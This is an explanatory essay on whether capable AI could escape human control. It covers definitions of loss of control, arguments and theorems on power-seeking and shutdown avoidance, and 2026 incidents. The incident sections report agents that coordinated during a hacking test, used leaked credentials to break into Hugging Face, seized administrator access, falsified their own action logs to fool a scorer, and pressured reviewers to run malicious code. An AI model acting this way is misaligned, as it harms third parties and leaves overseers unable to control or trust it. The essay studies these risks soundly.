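# Whether a highly capable AI could escape human control, with missile defence and financial markets as test cases

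## What it means for an AI to wake up, act on its own or escape control

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Films and novels usually picture it as an awakening, in which a machine becomes conscious, finds that it has wishes of its own and turns on its makers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to write, notes that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founders of computing, raised some version of the worry (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's Security Service, MI5, has warned of autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight, in a speech quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios," he added. He said that AI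 may never "mean" us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

The story of an AI waking up conflates four things that can occur separately. Consciousness means having experiences, so that it feels like something to be the system. Ability is what the system can do. Autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Misalignment is a mismatch between what the system in effect pursues and what its developers or users intend.

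Current accounts of what loss of control would require list ability, autonomy and misalignment, in slightly different words. They leave out consciousness, so we can ask whether a machine meets their conditions without settling what it feels. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, names three conditions in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio and colleagues give nearly the same list. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel.

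### From model to agent

An AI model is a very large set of numbers and a procedure for calculating with them. The numbers, which engineers call weights, determine how strongly thousands of simple units in a layered network influence one another. A language model takes in text, runs the calculation through its layers, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then adds that token to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this many times to produce a long answer.

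Bengio and colleagues describe how training produces a model's weights in stages, without any programmer writing them by hand. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make that error less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. Developers may show it worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tendencies led to rewarded outputs. The reward can come from human raters comparing answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

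Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they cannot fully predict the behaviour that results, so a system may turn out to be misaligned. Explaining why a misaligned system might go as far as resisting its operators requires a separate argument (see "Why an AI might resist human control").

An AI model is a file on a disk until someone runs it. To make a product, a company combines the model with other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The July *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. In practice, a person states a task and the agent works on it in a loop. The model produces text that the surrounding software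 treats as a command, for instance to open a web page or run a program. The software executes the command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command, until the task ends or someone stops it.

An AI acts on its own when it takes actions without a person approving each one. An agent can send forty emails overnight without having woken up, because someone connected a model to a mail account and left it running. Autonomy is a matter of degree and depends heavily on settings that people choose. For example, the same model can be set to wait for approval after drafting an email or to send it immediately. More capable systems are not necessarily more autonomous. A chatbot may solve hard mathematics problems but be unable to act outside its chat window, while a crude program connected directly to a stock exchange can place thousands of orders before anyone notices.

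### Why consciousness is a separate question

Software does not need to be conscious to cause serious harm. After a faulty update, a trading program that follows fixed rules and contains no AI model could send a flood of unintended orders and, within an hour, lose more money than its firm can survive losing. Something much like this happened to the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. Nobody supposes that such a program feels anything. It can do this damage because it has access to the market, acts quickly, and has an error that goes uncorrected for long enough.

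In the reverse case, which is imaginary, a computer has rich experiences but sits in a locked room with no network connection, tools or screen. It might suffer, and if it did, people would owe it some moral concern. But it could not move money or launch a missile, because consciousness alone gives it no power over anybody. The example excludes a screen because a system that can talk to people may persuade them to do things.

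A machine that acts to stay switched on is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Consciousness might lead to such behaviour, since a being that feels might fear being switched off, but a system without any inner life could act the same way if its training had happened to reward it. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define every capability relevant to loss of control, including deception, by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and state that their definitions assume nothing about consciousness. In practice, people's belief that AI systems are conscious could also weaken control, even if the belief is false. Bengio and colleagues note that people are forming stronger emotional attachments to these systems, and that some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons.

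As of 2026, research has not settled whether any AI system is conscious. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness even for humans, and a chatbot's statement that it has feelings is poor evidence, since it learned from text written by people who do. Some researchers take a theory developed for the brain and look for the matching structure inside a model. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when many specialised processes can draw on it at once. A July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues concerns a "global workspace" in language models. Evidence of such a structure helps explain how information moves through a model, but it would show that the model experiences anything only if the theory is right about humans and also applies to a machine built very differently. Even then, it would not show that the model has goals of its own, which is what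 matters for control.

Situational awareness is a model's usable information about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is a model, that developers can retrain it, or that its present task is probably a test. People often mistake it for consciousness, partly because of the name. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example from o3, an OpenAI model. Evaluators gave it a list of unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them complete, and its chain of thought included the possibility that the exercise was a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment.

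Situational awareness does not require an inner life. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low also uses information about itself. Situational awareness matters because, if a model behaves differently when the input looks like a test, a good laboratory result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

### What counts as losing control

Experts broadly agree that loss of control means people can no longer steer or stop a system, but they disagree about how severe and lasting the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its first thematic brief, published in September 2026, requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an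 autonomous AI system". This definition sets no minimum harm or duration.

In a *Q&A* (2026) with three of its researchers, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". The researchers expect this to happen gradually and grade it on five levels of severity. The important step is from Level 3, where the trouble is serious but people can still correct it, to Level 4, where they may be starting to lose that ability, perhaps because the system is concealing what it does or working against the safety mechanisms.

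These definitions can lead to different conclusions about a real case. An AI coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This was not loss of control by the safety report's standard, since people easily regained control, but it arguably was under a literal reading of the UN panel's words, because the user could not reliably direct the system.

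Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, noticed the same problem in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They therefore sorted events into three grades. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage.

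The lowest grade is deviation, meaning some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. Examples are the wiped database and a purchase that Operator, an OpenAI agent, made for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They set the threshold for loss of control at about $1.4 billion of losses, a figure they adapted from an American government assessment of national risks.

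Bounded loss of control comes above that line. It means great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, called "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time.

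Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction, the outcome of the remaining four scenarios. It has never happened, and experts disagree sharply about whether it could. Bengio and colleagues report that some find extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time.

The grades are useful, mainly because they give a deleted database and the end of humanity different labels, but the method behind them is rougher than the chart suggests. Stix and colleagues describe two dimensions, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), but they use the same estimate of economic damage for both. An event that is severe and brief therefore has no proper place on the chart. This gap matters for missile warning and financial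 markets, because a system that escapes control for ten minutes could do its most serious damage in that time and then be easy to switch off. Stix and colleagues also leave out small events partly because the concrete scenarios don't include any, but people who write scenarios about AI disasters have little reason to write about small ones. They do acknowledge that a deviation may be an early warning of something worse.

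The 2025 edition of the safety report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues asked whether that covered cases in which recovery was possible but very hard. The 2026 edition narrows this ambiguity with the phrase "extremely costly or impossible", which does cover such cases.

### Active loss, passive loss and the person in the loop

In active loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to direct or stop it. It might hide what it is doing or disable a monitor. Misalignment could cause this behaviour, but so could a person who designs or instructs a system to be hard to control. In passive loss, people stop exercising control that they could have kept, which can happen even when the system is neither hostile nor especially capable. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the 2025 safety report, lists the usual reasons: the system's decisions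 are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, people trust its output too much, or competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes misalignment from "pure malfunctions", in which a system breaks without pursuing any wrong goal. The runaway trading program is an example of a pure malfunction. Better training might correct misalignment but would not fix a faulty update, while a limit on what the program may spend before someone checks would help with both.

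Evidence for the habits behind passive loss comes from ordinary workplaces and experiments. One such habit is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected the system's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. A clinical study found that doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had fallen by about 6% after several months of working with AI support. These are small effects in narrow settings, and the second comes from a single study, but they suggest how human checking can weaken while the written procedures stay the same.

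Engineers and military planners use three phrases to describe how much control people have over a system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time.

A supervisor on the loop must be able to intervene in time. If a system completes an action two seconds after deciding on it, and its supervisor needs twenty seconds to understand what is on the screen, the supervisor is formally on the loop but in practice out of it. Making a system faster can therefore remove a person from the loop without any change to the rules. A person in the loop may have little more control if approval has become a reflex. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its July report, finds that having a human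 reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve results. It would instead assign people to decisions that involve high uncertainty, context or ethical judgement, and to work that no automatic check can yet verify.

It also matters what enforces the approval. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, but it made the purchase without asking. That safeguard depended on the model behaving as trained. A payment system that releases money only after a person confirms does not depend on the model's behaviour, although it still depends on the person reading what they confirm.

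Some oversight of AI no longer involves a person at every step. According to the House of Lords Library, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, designs arrangements in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and humans audit what the monitors flag. This saves a great deal of human attention, but humans don't audit anything the monitors miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight.

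## Why an AI might resist human control

The argument that an AI system might resist human control has three steps. First, training can leave a system with a goal that its developers did not intend. Second, almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps its options, its resources and its ability to act. Third, a system capable enough to work this out has a reason to prevent people from stopping it. A "goal" here is only an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards, and the argument does not require fear, hatred or a wish to live. A misaligned system would not necessarily resist, since it could pursue the wrong goal and still stop when an operator tells it to.

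### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward does not match what the developers want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none, then stopped watering and still collected the reward.

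A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. Thorstad's example is an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Collecting keys helped it to open chests, so training strengthened both habits, and the agent came to pursue keys for their own sake. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. More varied training might have prevented this, but a better measure of success would not have, because the measure was already correct.

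Thorstad thinks that neither problem, as observed so far, comes close to supporting predictions of catastrophe. The tomato and key agents were very simple systems with no information about what tomatoes or chests were for, whereas a language model is trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. He tested this with a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, to imagine itself in that position. It listed sensible research strategies, and when he suggested inducing tumours, it refused on the grounds that the purpose of a cure was to reduce suffering.

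The usual reply is that understanding what people value is different from pursuing it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. As the program becomes more intelligent, it will get better at losing, but it will not conclude that it ought to win, even after it has learned what people mean by "good". The GPT-4o exchange is also weak evidence, because it records a model's answer to a question about morals, while the worry is about what an agent does during a long task with tools. Agents have already broken explicit limits in such tasks (see "What AI agents have done outside their limits").

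Thorstad's stronger argument is that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. A system would be dangerous on a large scale only if it gave far too little weight to the harm of taking power from people, or valued something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. Known cases of misgeneralisation show that training can miss its target, but not that it misses by that much.

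### Why most goals favour staying switched on

An instrumental goal is one that is useful for achieving almost any other goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a list of them in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea from 2012. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both expected an intelligent agent to try to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, and Bostrom added developing technology. Bostrom combined this list with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine might want only to calculate the digits of pi, but it would still have reason to acquire more computers and to avoid being unplugged, because both would let it calculate more digits.

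*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats co-author Russell's line that a household robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even a robot that is completely indifferent to its own existence has a reason to keep running, because it can't bring the coffee if someone switches it off.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article that evolution gave humans their drive to survive and dominate, and that intelligence does not bring such a drive with it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites them among several writers who may be right that the concern comes from treating AI systems as if they were human. This is a good objection to the film story in which a machine wakes up and wants to rule, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

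Gallow raises a different objection to the argument, that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people do what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by first improving its own mind or hoarding resources, since that would delay the milk. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals, which limit one another. He could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

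The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on a much stronger claim than its defenders usually state. The claim, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", is that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power so far that people permanently lost theirs. The milk machine also shows that the details of a task matter, because an open-ended instruction, such as to maximise a fund's profits over the next ten years, leaves far more room for gathering resources than a brief errand does.

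### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner and colleagues tried to replace these informal arguments with a proof. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each state. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

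In a small example of this counting, an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch leads to permanent shutdown, and the right branch lets the agent settle in any one of three other outcomes. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and an outcome on the right gets it in the other 18. An agent that always goes where the reward is highest will therefore avoid shutdown in three quarters of the orders. With 99 outcomes on the right, it would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100. The agent does this without having been given a preference for survival, because most of the outcomes that could have the highest reward require it to stay on.

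The theorem generalises this count. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, once we relabel the states. Then, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost that catches the player ends the game. They keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the usual score with arbitrary rewards. Under most of these rewards, it is still best not to die immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of situations that a dead one cannot.

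In this work "power" has a technical meaning. It is the average, over a range of possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state onwards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, and V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, E is the average, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Power in this sense means having more options, and it doesn't have to involve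 controlling anyone.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result is far from a prediction. Their theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, while trained systems are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. The step that would matter most, from keeping options open to accumulating resources at other agents' expense, is only a conjecture. They also concede that designers usually try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random, but add that rewards that create no bad incentives may be hard to find.

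Gallow's results agree with part of this. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. A bias appears when one of the acts leads to further choices. If Sia can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for a later one, she will probably wait, because today's prize is only one of those she might like best. She also tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, to keep her present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement.

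Gallow shows that a preference for further choices can conflict with a preference for staying alive. In one example, Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same offer again. She will tend to play, since playing can lead to more choices and the safe option can't. Gallow also points out that a bias can make an act more likely while still leaving it unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

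Counting outcomes has another weakness, which Thorstad illustrates with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Changing the fork shows the same problem. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with five that differ only in the colour of a small light, and let the agent choose among them. The best outcome is now a shutdown state in five cases out of eight, so by the same count most agents would choose shutdown. Either the danger really is this easy to remove, or a sensible agent would treat all five states as the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. I think the second answer is clearly better, and it weakens the original argument too, because that argument also relies on counting states.

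Thorstad also questions what follows from the fact that most rearrangements of an agent's rewards would favour resistance. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. He could commit many other crimes against her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he was ever likely to become one, because upbringing doesn't shuffle values at random, and neither does training. The theorem therefore shows that goals compatible with shutdown are uncommon among all possible goals, but not how often training produces them.

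Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that they will. But he concludes that the claim may predict little, because without knowing an agent's final goals we cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. He thinks it better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. On this view, the argument is weakest for today's limited agents and gets stronger as systems become more capable.

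Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent would protect its goals from change, which matters because developers correct a misaligned model by retraining it. Gallow considers goal protection the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, because an agent that judges the future by its present desires will usually expect to do worse if it later acts on different ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reply that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. They may well be right that giving up a goal is not irrational, but Gallow's calculation concerns an agent that still has its old goal when it decides whether to permit retraining.

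### The off-switch game

Designers might avoid the problem by building a system that has a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

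Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. In general, its incentive to defer is

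Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is what the action is worth to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that worth, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The last term is the better of acting at once and switching off.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. Waiting is therefore worth 5 if the person errs 10% of the time, and 2, the same as acting at once, if they err 40% of the time. Above 40%, the robot does better by bypassing the person. The threshold is 40% because that is the robot's own chance of doing harm if it acts alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would.

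A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure that an action is worth +10, acting at once and waiting for a perfect judge are both worth 10, while waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time is worth only 9. Even a robot that is 95% sure should bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. Sometimes we would want a robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is certain and mistaken would also bypass its engineers.

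*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds communication to the model. The person signals a preference, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate that preference from the signal. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and even then it may still disable it, as the example with a 40% error rate shows. The practical advice is to avoid building AI systems on learning methods that don't account for uncertainty in their estimates.

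All these results assume that the robot already aims at the person's good. Uncertainty about human wishes can make such a robot accept correction, but not one that training has given a different aim. The tomato agent, for example, was rewarded according to what it could see, so a gardener reaching for the off switch would have given it no information about how to earn more reward, and being switched off could only have lost it reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a related point, that if the person's decision has nothing to do with the action's worth, waiting for it is never better than the best of the robot's other options.

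### Putting a probability on the argument

Carlsmith divided the whole argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave his own probability for each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The table gives the first five premises, with a running product for the probability that all the premises so far are true.

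| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
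| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |

The sixth premise is that such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, so he must have thought this premise very likely. He raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

These numbers are one person's judgement and, unlike an insurer's, are not based on data. Carlsmith called them "highly-unstable" and warned that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The product is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to each premise. Raising each of the five probabilities by ten percentage points would increase the product from about 5% to 13%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 2%. He noted that the product may be too low, because a long list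 of premises can lead people to understate the total when they hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and because a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true.

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows where people disagree. Carlsmith's doubts about the third premise resemble Thorstad's. Carlsmith thought that strong training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would expose many problems before release. On the fifth premise, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the end of human control. A system that seeks power must still obtain and keep it against opposition (see "What a takeover would require, and how control could be lost without one").

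### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the circumstances this argument assumes more than its logic. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so, as people and organisations learned to use them. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over its surroundings, and point out that people decide how much of that power to grant. They argue that a company would not hand important decisions to a system until it had proved reliable in less important work. A machine that followed its instructions too literally, like the one in the cancer story, would fail those early trials and never reach a position where it could do great harm.

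Much of this persuasively describes how careful organisations behave. Carlsmith himself expected early failures to lead to recalls, laws and better practice, and cited the reduced use of nuclear power after accidents as a precedent. But he thought that competition might reward less careful developers, and that fast progress would leave less time to learn from mistakes.

Reliable performance in minor tasks is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a dynamo, which runs the same way whether or not it is being inspected. An agent with a long-term goal could have a reason to behave well until it held more important responsibilities, and some models already behave differently when their input suggests a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguard works against blundering systems because people can see them fail. It would work against a system that could recognise a trial and conceal its aims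 only if people kept the ability to limit and stop the system after they had come to trust it.

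## What AI agents have done outside their limits

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems might act against the people running them came from experiments designed to look for such behaviour. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI had not asked for this, and it did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended.

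### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions excluded any other method. OpenAI ran the test in closed environments, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August 2026.

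Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because the flaw involved gave no way to reach the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, with no way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how they began communicating anyway. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service that many agents shared. Others found the request and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about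 700 of them had joined the attack.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to understand the scorer and find ways to fool it. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and the group began to search Hugging Face's private data for clues. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already knew how to produce.

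The two reports describe the motive differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and about 60 as motivated mainly by the scorer. The investigators had no time to check this sorting in detail, and many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. Still, the first press account, that the agents were after stolen answers, looks incomplete, because many of them were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution.

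The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Other agents gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. For several days nobody was directing or limiting these agents, but people regained control of the affected systems, so this was not loss of control by the strictest definitions.

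Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Unusual activity inside OpenAI set off an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

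OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that early failures keep unreliable systems out of important roles, because people saw the early failures and the tests still went on.

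### What the agents' records show

The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, which are useful evidence but may not fully reflect what drives a model's behaviour. In them, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did, but they led one agent to refuse to take part and another to veto a plan to email a real researcher for access to data.

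Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents in about 1,300 records that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone. At least 96 agents falsified some entries in the record of their own actions. The falsifications the researchers found were small trials, and the stated aim was to deceive the scorer. The researchers found little reasoning by the agents about hiding from people.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates in scope, agreed a list of seven questions with them and could remove confidential material from the report. They could not run the research model themselves. The records were too long for them to read in full, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and the investigators could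 not rule out that the reading agents had lied. The number of messages is therefore much better established than the reasons for them.

### Other incidents in 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the models took 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

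In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that the agent pressed human reviewers to run the code, altered earlier records when people questioned it, and considered continuing under another identity. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI's monitoring had detected unusual network traffic, and AISI began investigating within an hour.

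AISI accepted some responsibility. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes its admission that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do with it. The lack of explicit limits cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI said that the test prompt did prohibit the ways its model used the internet in its two actions. A missing rule against deceiving strangers also does not explain why an agent would do it.

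Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively when tasks were hard. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one company, but its rate cannot be calculated from these cases because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

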